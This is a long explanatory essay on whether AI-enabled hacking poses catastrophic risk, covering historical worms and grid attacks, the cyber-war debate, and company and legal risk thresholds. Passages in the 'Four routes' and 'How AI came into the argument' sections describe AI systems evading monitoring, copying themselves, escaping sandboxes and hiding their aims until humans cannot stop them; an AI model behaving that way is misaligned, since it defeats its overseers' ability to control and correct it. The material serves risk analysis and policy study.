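# Cyber-capable AI and catastrophic risk: how the argument developed and how security experts judge it

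## What would make a cyberattack a catastrophe

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to break into, disrupt or damage computers or networks. People have carried out cyberattacks since at least the 1980s, mostly for money, secrets or amusement, and most victims have recovered. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can now find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. They can also work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Some researchers, AI companies and governments think this makes cyberattacks a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass death or very large economic loss, though the exact threshold varies by law and company. Others mainly expect more of the crime and spying that computer users already face.

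### How an intrusion proceeds

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses one. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a guide from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), divides most attacks into four stages. In the survey stage, attackers study the target for weaknesses. In the delivery stage, they get to a point where they can use a weakness, for example by sending an email with a malicious attachment. In the breach stage, they gain access. In the final stage, which the guide calls "affect", they explore, take over more accounts and machines, and eventually steal, alter or destroy something. Many intrusions need no software flaw, because attackers can guess a password or obtain one through phishing, in which a fake email tricks an employee into handing it over.

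When a software maker learns of a vulnerability, it usually writes a patch to fix the flaw, and users install the patch sooner or later. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. Most attackers try cheap public tools first, which work because so many organisations neglect basic security. But once a zero-day becomes public, other people copy the technique, sometimes within days, and attackers who could never have found the flaw themselves can then use it against any unpatched machine.

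A malicious program's payload is the part that does the intended harm. In ransomware, the payload encrypts the victim's files, and the attackers demand money to unlock them. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, so a single release can hit thousands of organisations that its author never chose. Some attackers hijack large numbers of machines and control them together as a botnet, often to flood a website with traffic until it fails.

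Most cyberattacks are attacks on data. The attacker copies, encrypts or wipes it, and the victim loses money, secrets and days of work on its computers. The losses can be large, but a company can survive them. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost of one breach at Equifax, a credit firm that is still in business, at $221.5 million in the short term, at least $575 million in legal settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements.

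Attackers can also target operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as power plants, water works and factories. Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026) explains that controllers in these systems open valves, spin turbines and route power, and attributes the Venezuelan blackout of January 3, 2026 to American manipulation of such systems, alongside a conventional military operation. An attacker who can command a controller can cut off a service that people need to live, and may be able to break the machine behind it, which restoring backup files would not repair.

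Such equipment is also harder to defend than office computers. In *SoK*, a survey of AI and critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) list some of the reasons: the systems are old, they need to run continuously, and operators have few chances to test changes. Office networks are often connected to control networks, so an intrusion that starts with an email may reach the plant. A failure can then spread to other systems through shared software and suppliers, which is called a cascade.

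### Routine crime, catastrophe and extinction

Routine cybercrime already costs about $500 billion a year, according to *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research group GovAI. The report examined 27 estimates and then built its own from victim surveys and spending data, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total consists of about $200 billion in direct losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and clean-up costs for businesses, and $100 billion in further spending on defence. The losses come from a vast number of frauds, thefts and extortions, few of which make the news.

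A catastrophe causes losses of that order in a single event. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that to cause $100 billion in damage, an attack on the grid would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week, some ten thousand times more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record. In an older scenario by Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, summarised in Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout*, 93 million people lose power, some people die, water and transport fail, and losses reach up to $1 trillion. That is ten times GovAI's figure for about the same number of people, presumably because the total depends so much on how long the power stays off and what the analyst counts.

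These sums are hard to compare. A 20% rise in cybercrime would add $100 billion a year, according to Lukosiute and colleagues, which equals the cost of the blackout. But their total leaves out interrupted business, lost public services and deaths, which make up most of the harm from a blackout. A country can also absorb many small losses over a year more easily than a week in which nearly a third of its people have no electricity.

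An existential event is one that ends in human extinction or in the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Even the trillion-dollar blackout falls far short of this, since the survivors would repair the grid. The usual example is AI systems that permanently escape human control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about whether extinction by that path is plausible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists "cyber-systemic instability" among the broad pathways to civilizational catastrophe, and treats the step from catastrophe to an existential outcome separately. It is right to separate them, because someone who has shown that the blackout could happen still has to make most of the case for extinction.

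### What a language model adds

The most obvious change is that attackers need less skill. This continues an older trend. *Tracking the unseen* (2026), a report from the UN's crime research institute, UNICRI, describes how criminals with little technical expertise can already buy hacking as a service. A model goes further if it can adapt to a target that its user does not understand. In a study for the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues compared AI agents with people in offensive operations and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026). Researchers use the term "uplift" for the ability a model adds beyond what an attacker could do with existing tools.

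Labour costs matter more for harder attacks. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) define an "elite exploit" as one that spreads without user action, gives high control over a machine and works on widely used software. They think one plausibly costs between $100,000 and $10 million to develop, much of it for skilled hackers' time. With a model that could do this work, an attacker would pay for computing instead of wages. Agents can also carry out tasks in an intrusion faster than human operators, and the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* concludes that less sophisticated criminal groups could therefore attempt large-scale attacks.

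Many copies of one model can also run at once. This may be the biggest change, because the strongest attackers owe much of their strength to numbers. Halstead and Righetti rank attackers on a RAND scale that roughly tracks headcount. At the bottom are perhaps a million hobbyists, each able to put several days and up to $1,000 into an operation. A well-known criminal group can put in ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. About five states can assign 1,000 experts to one operation for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. If copies of a model can stand in for experts, a small group can move up this scale without hiring anyone. It probably can't reach the top, where states also have legal cover, intercepted communications and access built up over decades.

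Defenders can use the same models. The offense-defense balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. In *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a US expert consultation, the National Academies expect attackers to benefit first. A defender has to guard against every flaw, since an attacker needs only one. Searching for flaws is also easier to speed up than checking alerts, coordinating teams and installing patches without breaking anything. In the longer run, the National Academies think defenders could gain the advantage because they can see into their own systems, which outsiders mostly cannot do.

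### Four routes to catastrophe

Arguments about catastrophic risk connect hacking to disaster in four ways, and an objection to one often doesn't apply to the others. A risk model is a structured account of how hacking could lead to disaster, including how likely the harm is and how large. Few risk models exist for AI and cyberattacks.

The simplest route to catastrophe is people using AI to cause direct damage. This requires that AI gives more attackers the means to build a powerful attack, that some of them are willing to launch it, that it hits enough systems at once, and that the damage outlasts the victims' ability to recover. The most disputed premise is that better hacking produces damage on that scale. It might for worms, since one exploit can reach millions of machines, and Halstead and Righetti regard the exploit as the main bottleneck. GovAI found no such narrow bottleneck for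 attacks on the power grid. The hard part of those attacks is coordinating many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets, and a model that finds flaws does only some of that work.

A cyberattack that does little damage itself could still lead to catastrophe if it escalates into a war between states. One government's hackers or AI agents might enter another's military or essential networks, and the victims might be unable to tell quickly who the intruders are or whether they are spying or preparing to strike. If the victims respond with force, the exchange could grow into a war, at worst a nuclear one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports on a July 2025 roundtable whose participants thought that even short-lived autonomy in AI agents could create new problems of control, escalation and attribution. It is doubtful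 that the victims would respond with force, because fear of escalation also restrains governments. GovAI cites this fear as a reason the most capable states seem unwilling to attack a power grid outside active conflict.

An intrusion can also supply the means for some other disaster. For example, thieves could copy an AI company's model weights (the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities), remove the model's safeguards, and carry out an attack with a biological weapon that the model helped them make. Participants at the 2025 roundtable thought that security at the leading AI companies lagged behind the value of what they hold, and that groups unable to train such a model could still weaponize a stolen one. Someone could also sabotage a model during development by planting a hidden objective, though nobody has established that this would work in practice. Most of the argument is about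 uplift, or whether a stolen model would give the thieves an ability they lacked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence on uplift for biological weapons mixed. Earlier studies found little or no effect, while a later one found that a model helped substantially with tasks used as stand-ins for weapons work.

In all of these cases, people use the AI system as a tool to do harm, which is called "misuse". In loss of control, an AI system causes harm by acting against its operators' wishes when they cannot readily stop it. In this scenario, the system pursues aims its developers did not intend. It can evade monitoring, break into other computers and copy itself there, and its operators have given it enough access to start. It then uses the computers it controls to cause large-scale harm to people. That last step is the most disputed. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute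 a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), which takes the danger seriously, criticizes well-known accounts of loss of control for never specifying how the damage would come about. Some experts also reject the earlier steps, because they expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them.

Misuse can lead to loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that people might deliberately release a highly autonomous system, which could leave "no clear path to regaining control".

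### Why estimates are poor

Severe cyberattacks are rare, and catastrophic ones have not happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from a standard insurance model, in which total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event. To use it, an analyst needs to know how often events occur and how the losses vary in size. A car insurer gets both from past claims, but for advanced AI there are hardly any claims, and analysts cannot even list the kinds of event to count. They may then be tempted to infer future risks only from past experience, which Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem. They propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate their probabilities and losses. That should help analysts overlook fewer risks, but the probabilities are still judgements.

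Estimates of the damage from past attacks also differ widely. In and around one congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Halstead and Righetti, who collected these figures, note that many early estimates came from consultancies that did not share their methods and may have benefited from large totals. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise finds that most estimates of cybercrime losses, including widely cited ones, give no technical details of how the data were collected or analysed. Even GovAI's two damage reports, which share two authors, give very different figures for the 2017 WannaCry worm. One cites $10 billion as a high-end cost, while the other estimates about $1 billion.

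Attackers also adapt, so a forecast that assumes their habits stay fixed will miss changes in how they operate. At the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 roundtable, participants said criminals were slow to adopt AI because phishing and stolen passwords already paid well. They expected attackers to shift towards deceiving people as AI helped defenders fix software flaws.

Most victims of cyberattacks recover. Firms rebuild their systems, and some of the "loss" in the published figures is only sales that went to a rival or happened a month later. This is decent evidence about ordinary attacks, but much weaker evidence about an attack that hits thousands of organisations at once, including the ones that would normally do the repairs.

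Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to directly detect an incremental AI-driven rise in cybercrime. The baseline cost of cybercrime is somewhere between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year, so an extra $100 billion a year could go unnoticed.

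## The worst attacks before 2022 and the first warnings about AI

People who expect AI to cause a catastrophic cyberattack and people who doubt it mostly cite the same few attacks from before 2022. Most of these attacks could have done far more damage than they did, so what they suggest about the risk from AI depends on what limited the damage.

### The Morris worm

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, which was then a research network of about 60,000 computers. According to a friend, Morris only wanted to see if it could be done. The worm exploited flaws in two common Unix programs, guessed weak passwords, and used a feature that let users move between computers without logging in again. Morris expected administrators to block the worm by making clean machines look infected, so he programmed it to install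 a new copy about one time in seven even when a machine looked infected. That was far too often, and copies piled up on the same machines until the machines stopped working.

Thousands of computers had the worm by the next morning, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's investigative agency. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but it had clogged the network and they arrived too late. University programmers found the flaws and posted patches within about a day, and most sites were clean by the evening of November 4. Many sites had disconnected from the network, which protected them but made it harder to get the patches.

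Newspapers reported that the worm had infected about 6,000 computers. GAO traced the number to an estimate that 10% of the machines at MIT were infected, a rate that someone apparently then applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly thought 1,000 to 3,000 was closer, and put the losses between $100,000 and $10 million, a range too wide to be of much use. Two large government laboratories calculated their own losses at $72,500 and $100,000, mostly in staff time.

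The worm destroyed no files, though experts told GAO that a slightly different version could have erased them, or altered them for weeks without being noticed. But *The internet worm*, a NASA report, cautions that an attack on an open network shows little about the closed networks that run critical operations. After the worm, the US government funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to future emergencies. A court gave Morris three years' probation and a fine of about $10,000.

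### When individuals launched worms

Halstead and Righetti use the researcher Tom Johansmeyer's list of 17 worms. Each hit many companies, and someone claimed it had done over $800 million in damage. Thirteen of the worms date from 1999 to 2004. Nobody has identified all of their creators, but many seem to have been individuals or small groups.

Worms took little work to make at the time. By one estimate, ILOVEYOU took one person two weeks to make, and it reached about 50 million computers within ten days of its release in 2000. It arrived as an email from someone the recipient knew, then sent itself to everyone in the recipient's address book. GAO's *Information Security* notes that only Windows users who opened the attachment were at risk. Some later worms spread without anyone opening an attachment. In January 2003, SQL Slammer reached 90% of the machines it could infect within ten minutes,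 six months after a patch for the flaw it exploited came out.

Some worm writers wanted money, for instance from using infected machines to send spam. Others wanted to cause disruption or show off, as the people behind ILOVEYOU and Sasser apparently did. Nobody knows the motive for nearly a third of the worms on the list. Only two of the thirteen early worms damaged data, and most of the others caused harm by flooding networks with traffic.

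Damage figures from this period deserve very little trust. Many of the largest came from one security firm, Mi2g, whose data imply that damage rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey of American organisations found a 1.6-fold rise. Halstead and Righetti calculate that using the survey's growth rate would cut the 2003 total from $120 billion to $4 billion. Bekker's *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (2004) reports that Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson of the International Computer Science Institute roughly estimated the damage from the worst plausible worm attack on the United States at $50 billion. Real attacks are unlikely to have done more than twice that much damage in 2003, as the $120 billion total implies.

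Large worms then became rare, partly because computers became harder to infect. In 2003 Microsoft introduced better email filtering and a regular schedule of patches. The next year it changed the default update settings in Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date software rose from 5% to 90%. Fear of prosecution also contributed. A Ukrainian criminal group infected about 10 million machines with the Conficker worm in 2008 but hardly used the botnet because it was worried about the police. The only worm in Johansmeyer's data between Conficker and 2017 is Stuxnet, a government operation.

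Halstead and Righetti conclude that lower-skilled hackers stopped launching big worms because they no longer could, which suggests that AI might bring such worms back. This is plausible but probably not the whole explanation. Criminals have also found better ways to make money, such as ransomware aimed at particular companies, and a worm that spreads widely attracts a lot of unwanted attention. These reasons don't explain why hackers who only wanted attention or destruction stopped, so the argument is stronger for them.

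States can still build such worms but usually have good reasons not to. A worm may spread back to the country that launched it or provoke retaliation. A government that uses a rare exploit in a conspicuous attack probably can't use it for spying afterwards. A government that wants to destroy something can often do it more reliably with conventional weapons. The states behind the best-known later attacks had either a particular enemy or a particular need for money.

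### Stuxnet and the Ukrainian blackouts

The United States and Israel built Stuxnet to damage uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, though neither government has officially admitted it. The plant's control systems were not on the internet, so the worm travelled on USB sticks and across local networks. It reached roughly 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran, but its payload stayed inactive unless it found the particular Siemens control systems that Natanz used. There it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators normal readings. A security company in Belarus discovered the worm in June 2010, after which software makers patched the flaws it used and antivirus firms learned to detect it. The code also had an end date in 2012.

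Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. They inferred this from inspectors' counts of machines that Iran had removed. This evidence is indirect, because Iranian centrifuges often broke anyway. The attack may have delayed enrichment by several months. In Johansmeyer's data, the damage is $2.9 billion, but Halstead and Righetti could not find a source for that number and left Stuxnet out of the 17 worms they counted.

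Stuxnet showed that a worm could get into a closed network and break machinery, but it was expensive and damaged one plant. Estimates for the malware and its exploits run from $3 million to $20 million. The head of the CIA at the time put the whole operation at $1 billion to $2 billion, including spies and mock centrifuges for testing. An AI model that writes exploits would cut the cost of the malware by a much larger share than the cost of the whole operation.

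The attacks on Ukraine's power grid were less sophisticated but affected far more people. On December 23, 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers, who presumably aimed to disrupt and intimidate a country Russia was already fighting. The hackers had broken in months earlier through phishing emails, and had then stolen staff passwords and studied the control systems. On the day of the attack, they opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, wiped computers, and flooded a call centre with calls so customers could not report the outage. No part of the attack spread by itself, so the hackers had to prepare it separately for each company.

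Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The companies could not fully rely on their control systems for months afterwards. A more automated grid might have taken longer to restore, because its operators would have had less practice running it manually.

Nobody seems to have published a credible dollar estimate for the 2015 blackout, so hours without power are an easier way to compare it with GovAI's hypothetical $100 billion blackout. Six hours for 225,000 customers is at most 1.35 million customer-hours, and a week for 100 million people is nearly 17 billion person-hours. The comparison is rough because a customer can be a whole household, but the ratio is close to GovAI's figure of ten thousand.

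A year later the same group blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour, this time using malware called Industroyer that could operate the breakers itself. The security firm Dragos later argued from the code that the hackers had also tried to disable protective equipment so that restoring the power would cause physical damage, but that a programming error stopped them. If that is right, they wanted a much longer blackout than they got, though nobody knows how much equipment would have broken.

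### WannaCry and NotPetya

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that belonged to the US National Security Agency, including a Windows exploit called EternalBlue. Two states used the exploit in worms within about two months, even though Microsoft had already released a patch.

North Korea apparently built the first of these, WannaCry, to raise money. On May 12 the worm began encrypting files and demanding ransoms. The attackers had no way to match a payment to a victim's computer, and very few victims paid. But the worm infected about 230,000 machines in roughly seven hours, and the number doubled about every 70 minutes. Then Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, noticed that it was trying to contact a web address that did not exist. He registered the address for a small fee and found that he had activated a kill switch, which stopped the worm from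 encrypting most newly infected machines. It is unclear why the attackers included the kill switch. Hutchins thinks the worm may have got out before they meant to release it.

The best data on WannaCry's costs come from England's National Health Service. One study put the cost to hospitals at about £6 million and found no rise in deaths, while the government put the total cost to the service at £92 million. Halstead and Righetti extrapolate from the hospital study to about $1 billion worldwide, and get an upper bound of about $4 billion by a different method. But if the world economy lost the same share as the health service did, the worldwide cost would be anywhere from $4.4 billion to $68 billion, depending on which British figure is used. Halstead and Righetti say they have little confidence in their estimate, and the available data probably don't justify much more.

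NotPetya followed on June 27. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no way to get their files back. Unlike WannaCry, which used EternalBlue to jump from one network to another, NotPetya used it only to spread within a network, so most of the damage was in Ukraine. It still reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices. The shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in Ukraine and came close to losing all its data, but one backup server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline.

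No one found a kill switch for NotPetya. It ran out of connected machines, and the victims then had to rebuild their systems.

The usual damage figure for NotPetya, $10 billion, comes from Tom Bossert, the White House's homeland security adviser at the time. Nobody has published the calculation behind it. A study by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues gives better evidence. They found eight firms outside Ukraine that reported combined losses of $1.8 billion, then compared those firms' customers with similar companies that the attack had not affected. The customers' profits were lower by about $7.3 billion. The total of $9.1 billion excludes all governments and Ukrainian companies, although about three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. It also ignores any gains by competitors.

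Halstead and Righetti also estimated the worldwide cost from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the attack cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, and got only $2.6 billion. They trust this estimate less, partly because the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary", and they settle on about $10 billion. Even if that is right, dollars are a poor measure of the damage in Ukraine. One official said the worm disabled a tenth of the country's computers, half of them beyond repair, yet the minister's figure comes to only about $560 million because Ukraine is much poorer than the other countries affected.

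Halstead and Righetti think that worst-case versions of either worm could have cost around $100 billion. A sceptic could fairly reply that, by their estimates, the two actual worms cost perhaps $14 billion at most, even with an exploit from one of the world's best-funded spy agencies. But a mistake by WannaCry's creators limited its damage, and it would be unwise to count on the next attackers making one.

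### The dispute over cyber war

American officials and consultants had been warning of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" since the 1990s. The best-known warning came in October 2012, when Leon Panetta, then US Secretary of Defense, said in a speech that attackers could derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate water supplies and shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. He said several such attacks might come at once.

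Thomas Rid, a political scientist then at King's College London, disagreed in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, first an article in 2012 and then a book in 2013. He used a definition of war from the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz, under which an act of war must be potentially lethal, be a means of forcing an opponent to do something, and serve a political purpose. Rid argued that no known cyberattack met all three conditions. Stuxnet, for example, had a political purpose but killed nobody. He classed the politically motivated attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion, which are all much older than computers. He also thought such attacks could make conflict less violent, since a state that can disable a machine remotely has less reason to bomb it.

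John Stone, a colleague of Rid's, replied in 2013 that violence in war can consist of breaking things as well as killing people. On that view, an attack like Stuxnet could be an act of war. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued the same year that a cyberattack by itself rarely forces a country to give anything up, because the damage is mostly temporary, and that such attacks are mainly useful alongside conventional force.

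Events since then have mostly gone as Rid and Gartzke expected. Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems at the start of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but its missiles and drones have done far more damage to the Ukrainian grid than its hackers have. The American operation that blacked out parts of Venezuela in January 2026 likewise came with a conventional attack. Courts in New Jersey also had to decide whether a cyberattack counted as war, after insurers refused to pay for the drug company Merck's NotPetya losses of about $1.4 billion because its policies excluded acts of war. They ruled for Merck, reasoning that the exclusion covered only traditional military action.

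There have been some deaths, though nothing like what Panetta described. In 2025 a London hospital trust said that a 2024 ransomware attack on a blood-testing company had contributed to one patient's death. The attackers were criminals after money, so this would not count as war under Rid's definition either.

But a cyberattack can be a catastrophe without being an act of war. NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage but was not war in Rid's sense, and neither would be a much worse worm released by a teenager with no political aim. The record is decent evidence that the states able to carry out Panetta's scenario have not wanted to. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if many other people could do it too.

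### How AI came into the argument

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom listed hacking as one of six "superpowers" that a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans might have. The others are improving its own intelligence, strategy, manipulating people, technological research and making money. A system confined to one computer could use hacking to escape, then take over other machines to run on, steal money, and eventually seize control of infrastructure or military robots. In Bostrom's main takeover scenario, the system hides its aims until humans can no longer stop it.

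Bostrom gave no date for any of this, and hacking was not essential to it, because he thought a system good enough at improving its own intelligence could acquire the other powers as needed. His argument is largely about what a superintelligence could do by definition, so it didn't depend on evidence from the AI of 2014, which could do none of this, but it is also hard to test. It gives little idea of how good at hacking a weaker system must be before it becomes dangerous. Bostrom also mostly assumed that defenders would not have AI of similar ability.

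In August 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas, where seven computer systems competed for hours without human help. Each had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, write exploits to prove that the flaws were real, and patch its own copies without breaking them. DARPA hoped that such systems would eventually reduce attackers' advantage by finding and fixing flaws within minutes or hours, when they would otherwise stay open for months.

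The contest proved that a machine could do the whole job, but only under easy conditions. The organisers commissioned programs specially for it and ran them on a stripped-down operating system with seven basic functions, where an ordinary one has hundreds. The systems relied mostly on established techniques for analysing programs, with little machine learning. The winner, Mayhem, competed against human teams at a hacking contest that same week and came last. These results did not show whether the approach would work on real software, or whether organisations would install machine-made patches any faster than the human-made ones they already neglected.

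In February 2018 Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which looked about five years ahead. Their main argument about hacking was that AI would reduce the labour it required. Convincing messages take time to research and write, so an attacker could send a crude message to a million people or a convincing one to a few. AI would weaken that trade-off, allowing more people to carry out attacks and each attacker to aim at more victims. They also expected AI to speed up the search for software flaws and make attacks harder to trace.

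Brundage and colleagues had some evidence for their warning about phishing. In 2016 two researchers at the security firm ZeroFOX built a program that wrote personalised Twitter messages containing a link, and in a test on about 90 users, at least 30% clicked it. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that the publicly known uses of AI for attacks were still experiments by researchers. They did not estimate how likely a serious attack was or how much damage it would do, and they had no data on whether criminals would bother with AI when ordinary phishing already worked.

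"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", published in February 2018, was right about the general direction but mostly envisaged specialised tools, such as one program for writing phishing messages and another for finding software flaws. OpenAI released its first GPT language model four months later. By the end of the five years the report covered, ChatGPT was publicly available and could write both phishing emails and computer code.

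## How companies and lawmakers defined catastrophic cyber risk, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the most powerful AI models report their safety tests to the US government. The order named three dangerous abilities such models might have: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across a wide range of targets, and evading human control through deception. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but most company policies and laws on severe AI risk still use roughly these categories.

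Companies were writing their own policies at the same time. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December and listed cybersecurity as one of four kinds of risk to track. Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in May 2024, the same month that other developers promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar policies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes these policies as a foundation for the later laws in California, New York and the European Union, which helps explain why the laws resemble them.

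Cyber is also on these lists because it could make the other risks worse. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that a model able to get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring could stop the company from tracking any other danger. A sandbox is a closed environment where developers run a model so that it cannot reach other systems.

### Company thresholds

OpenAI calls harm severe when thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or when the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The company sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which it has said it will apply stronger safeguards. A model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI has committed not to release such a model without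 safeguards against misuse.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. At that level OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release, and its 2025 framework commits it to halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

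OpenAI's models reached both the High and Critical levels within a year. In December 2025 the company said it was planning as though each new model could be High. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the score of OpenAI's models on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. In September its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the first Critical model, which had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working exploits. OpenAI released the model two days later with a *Safety overview* (2026), and initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

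Other companies set different thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the published ones. Amazon's threshold depends on whether a model would let a moderately skilled person discover and exploit valuable new vulnerabilities. Magic, a small coding company, has several tests. One is whether a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

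The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework set the threshold at enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This describes risk more directly than most of the other thresholds do, but it gives no number. The April 2026 version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, keeps cyber as one of three kinds of misuse. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that version, welcomes its new lower warning levels but criticises the company for still relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

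Anthropic has treated cyber more loosely than biology. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, required stricter safeguards for a model that could substantially help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. For hacking, the policy only identified the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks as a concern. Jackson and colleagues list no risk level for it. By January 2026, the company had written cyber risk tiers in a separate compliance document. The policy itself has since changed a good deal, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is largely about recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. Anthropic still restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 because of how well it could hack.

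Meta started from outcomes. In its *Frontier AI Framework* of 2025, an outcome had to meet four criteria to count as catastrophic:

- There is a plausible causal path to it.
- The harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- It is "net new", meaning that nobody could achieve it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 and without generative AI.
- People would feel its effects immediately, or there would be no feasible way to remedy them.

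OpenAI uses nearly the same criteria to choose which risks to track, with credit to Meta, and adds that the ability must be measurable. Under the last criterion, the harm can be either immediate or irreparable. This matters for cyber because victims can repair most of the damage from hacking, so hardly any cyberattack would qualify if the harm had to be irreparable. A week-long blackout qualifies because people feel it at once.

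Meta then named three cyber outcomes: the fully automated takeover of a company network that follows best security practice, the automated discovery and exploitation of serious zero-days in popular software before defenders could find them, and widespread economic damage from automated scams. The third is hard to reconcile with Meta's own criteria, since scams are the most ordinary kind of cybercrime and harm one victim at a time.

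### Legal definitions

California's legislature first tried to define catastrophic cyber risk in 2024, with SB 1047. The bill covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, if an AI model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which is narrower. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"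 to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

The law treats cyber risk as a danger from autonomous AI systems and mostly leaves out people's use of AI as a hacking tool. Harm generally doesn't count if a model helps a criminal gang write a worm, though it would if the model helped a terrorist make a biological weapon. This gap is strange because people directing AI tools have been the more familiar threat.

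The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

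New York's RAISE Act began with a slightly different definition. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. Except in cases involving weapons, it covered only crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on condition of amendments, which rewrote it to largely follow California's law.

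The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk, without a death or dollar threshold, as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of California's figure. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to assess four named risks. One is "cyber offence", which includes making large-scale, sophisticated attacks easier for malicious people. This covers the gang's worm, which California's definition leaves out.

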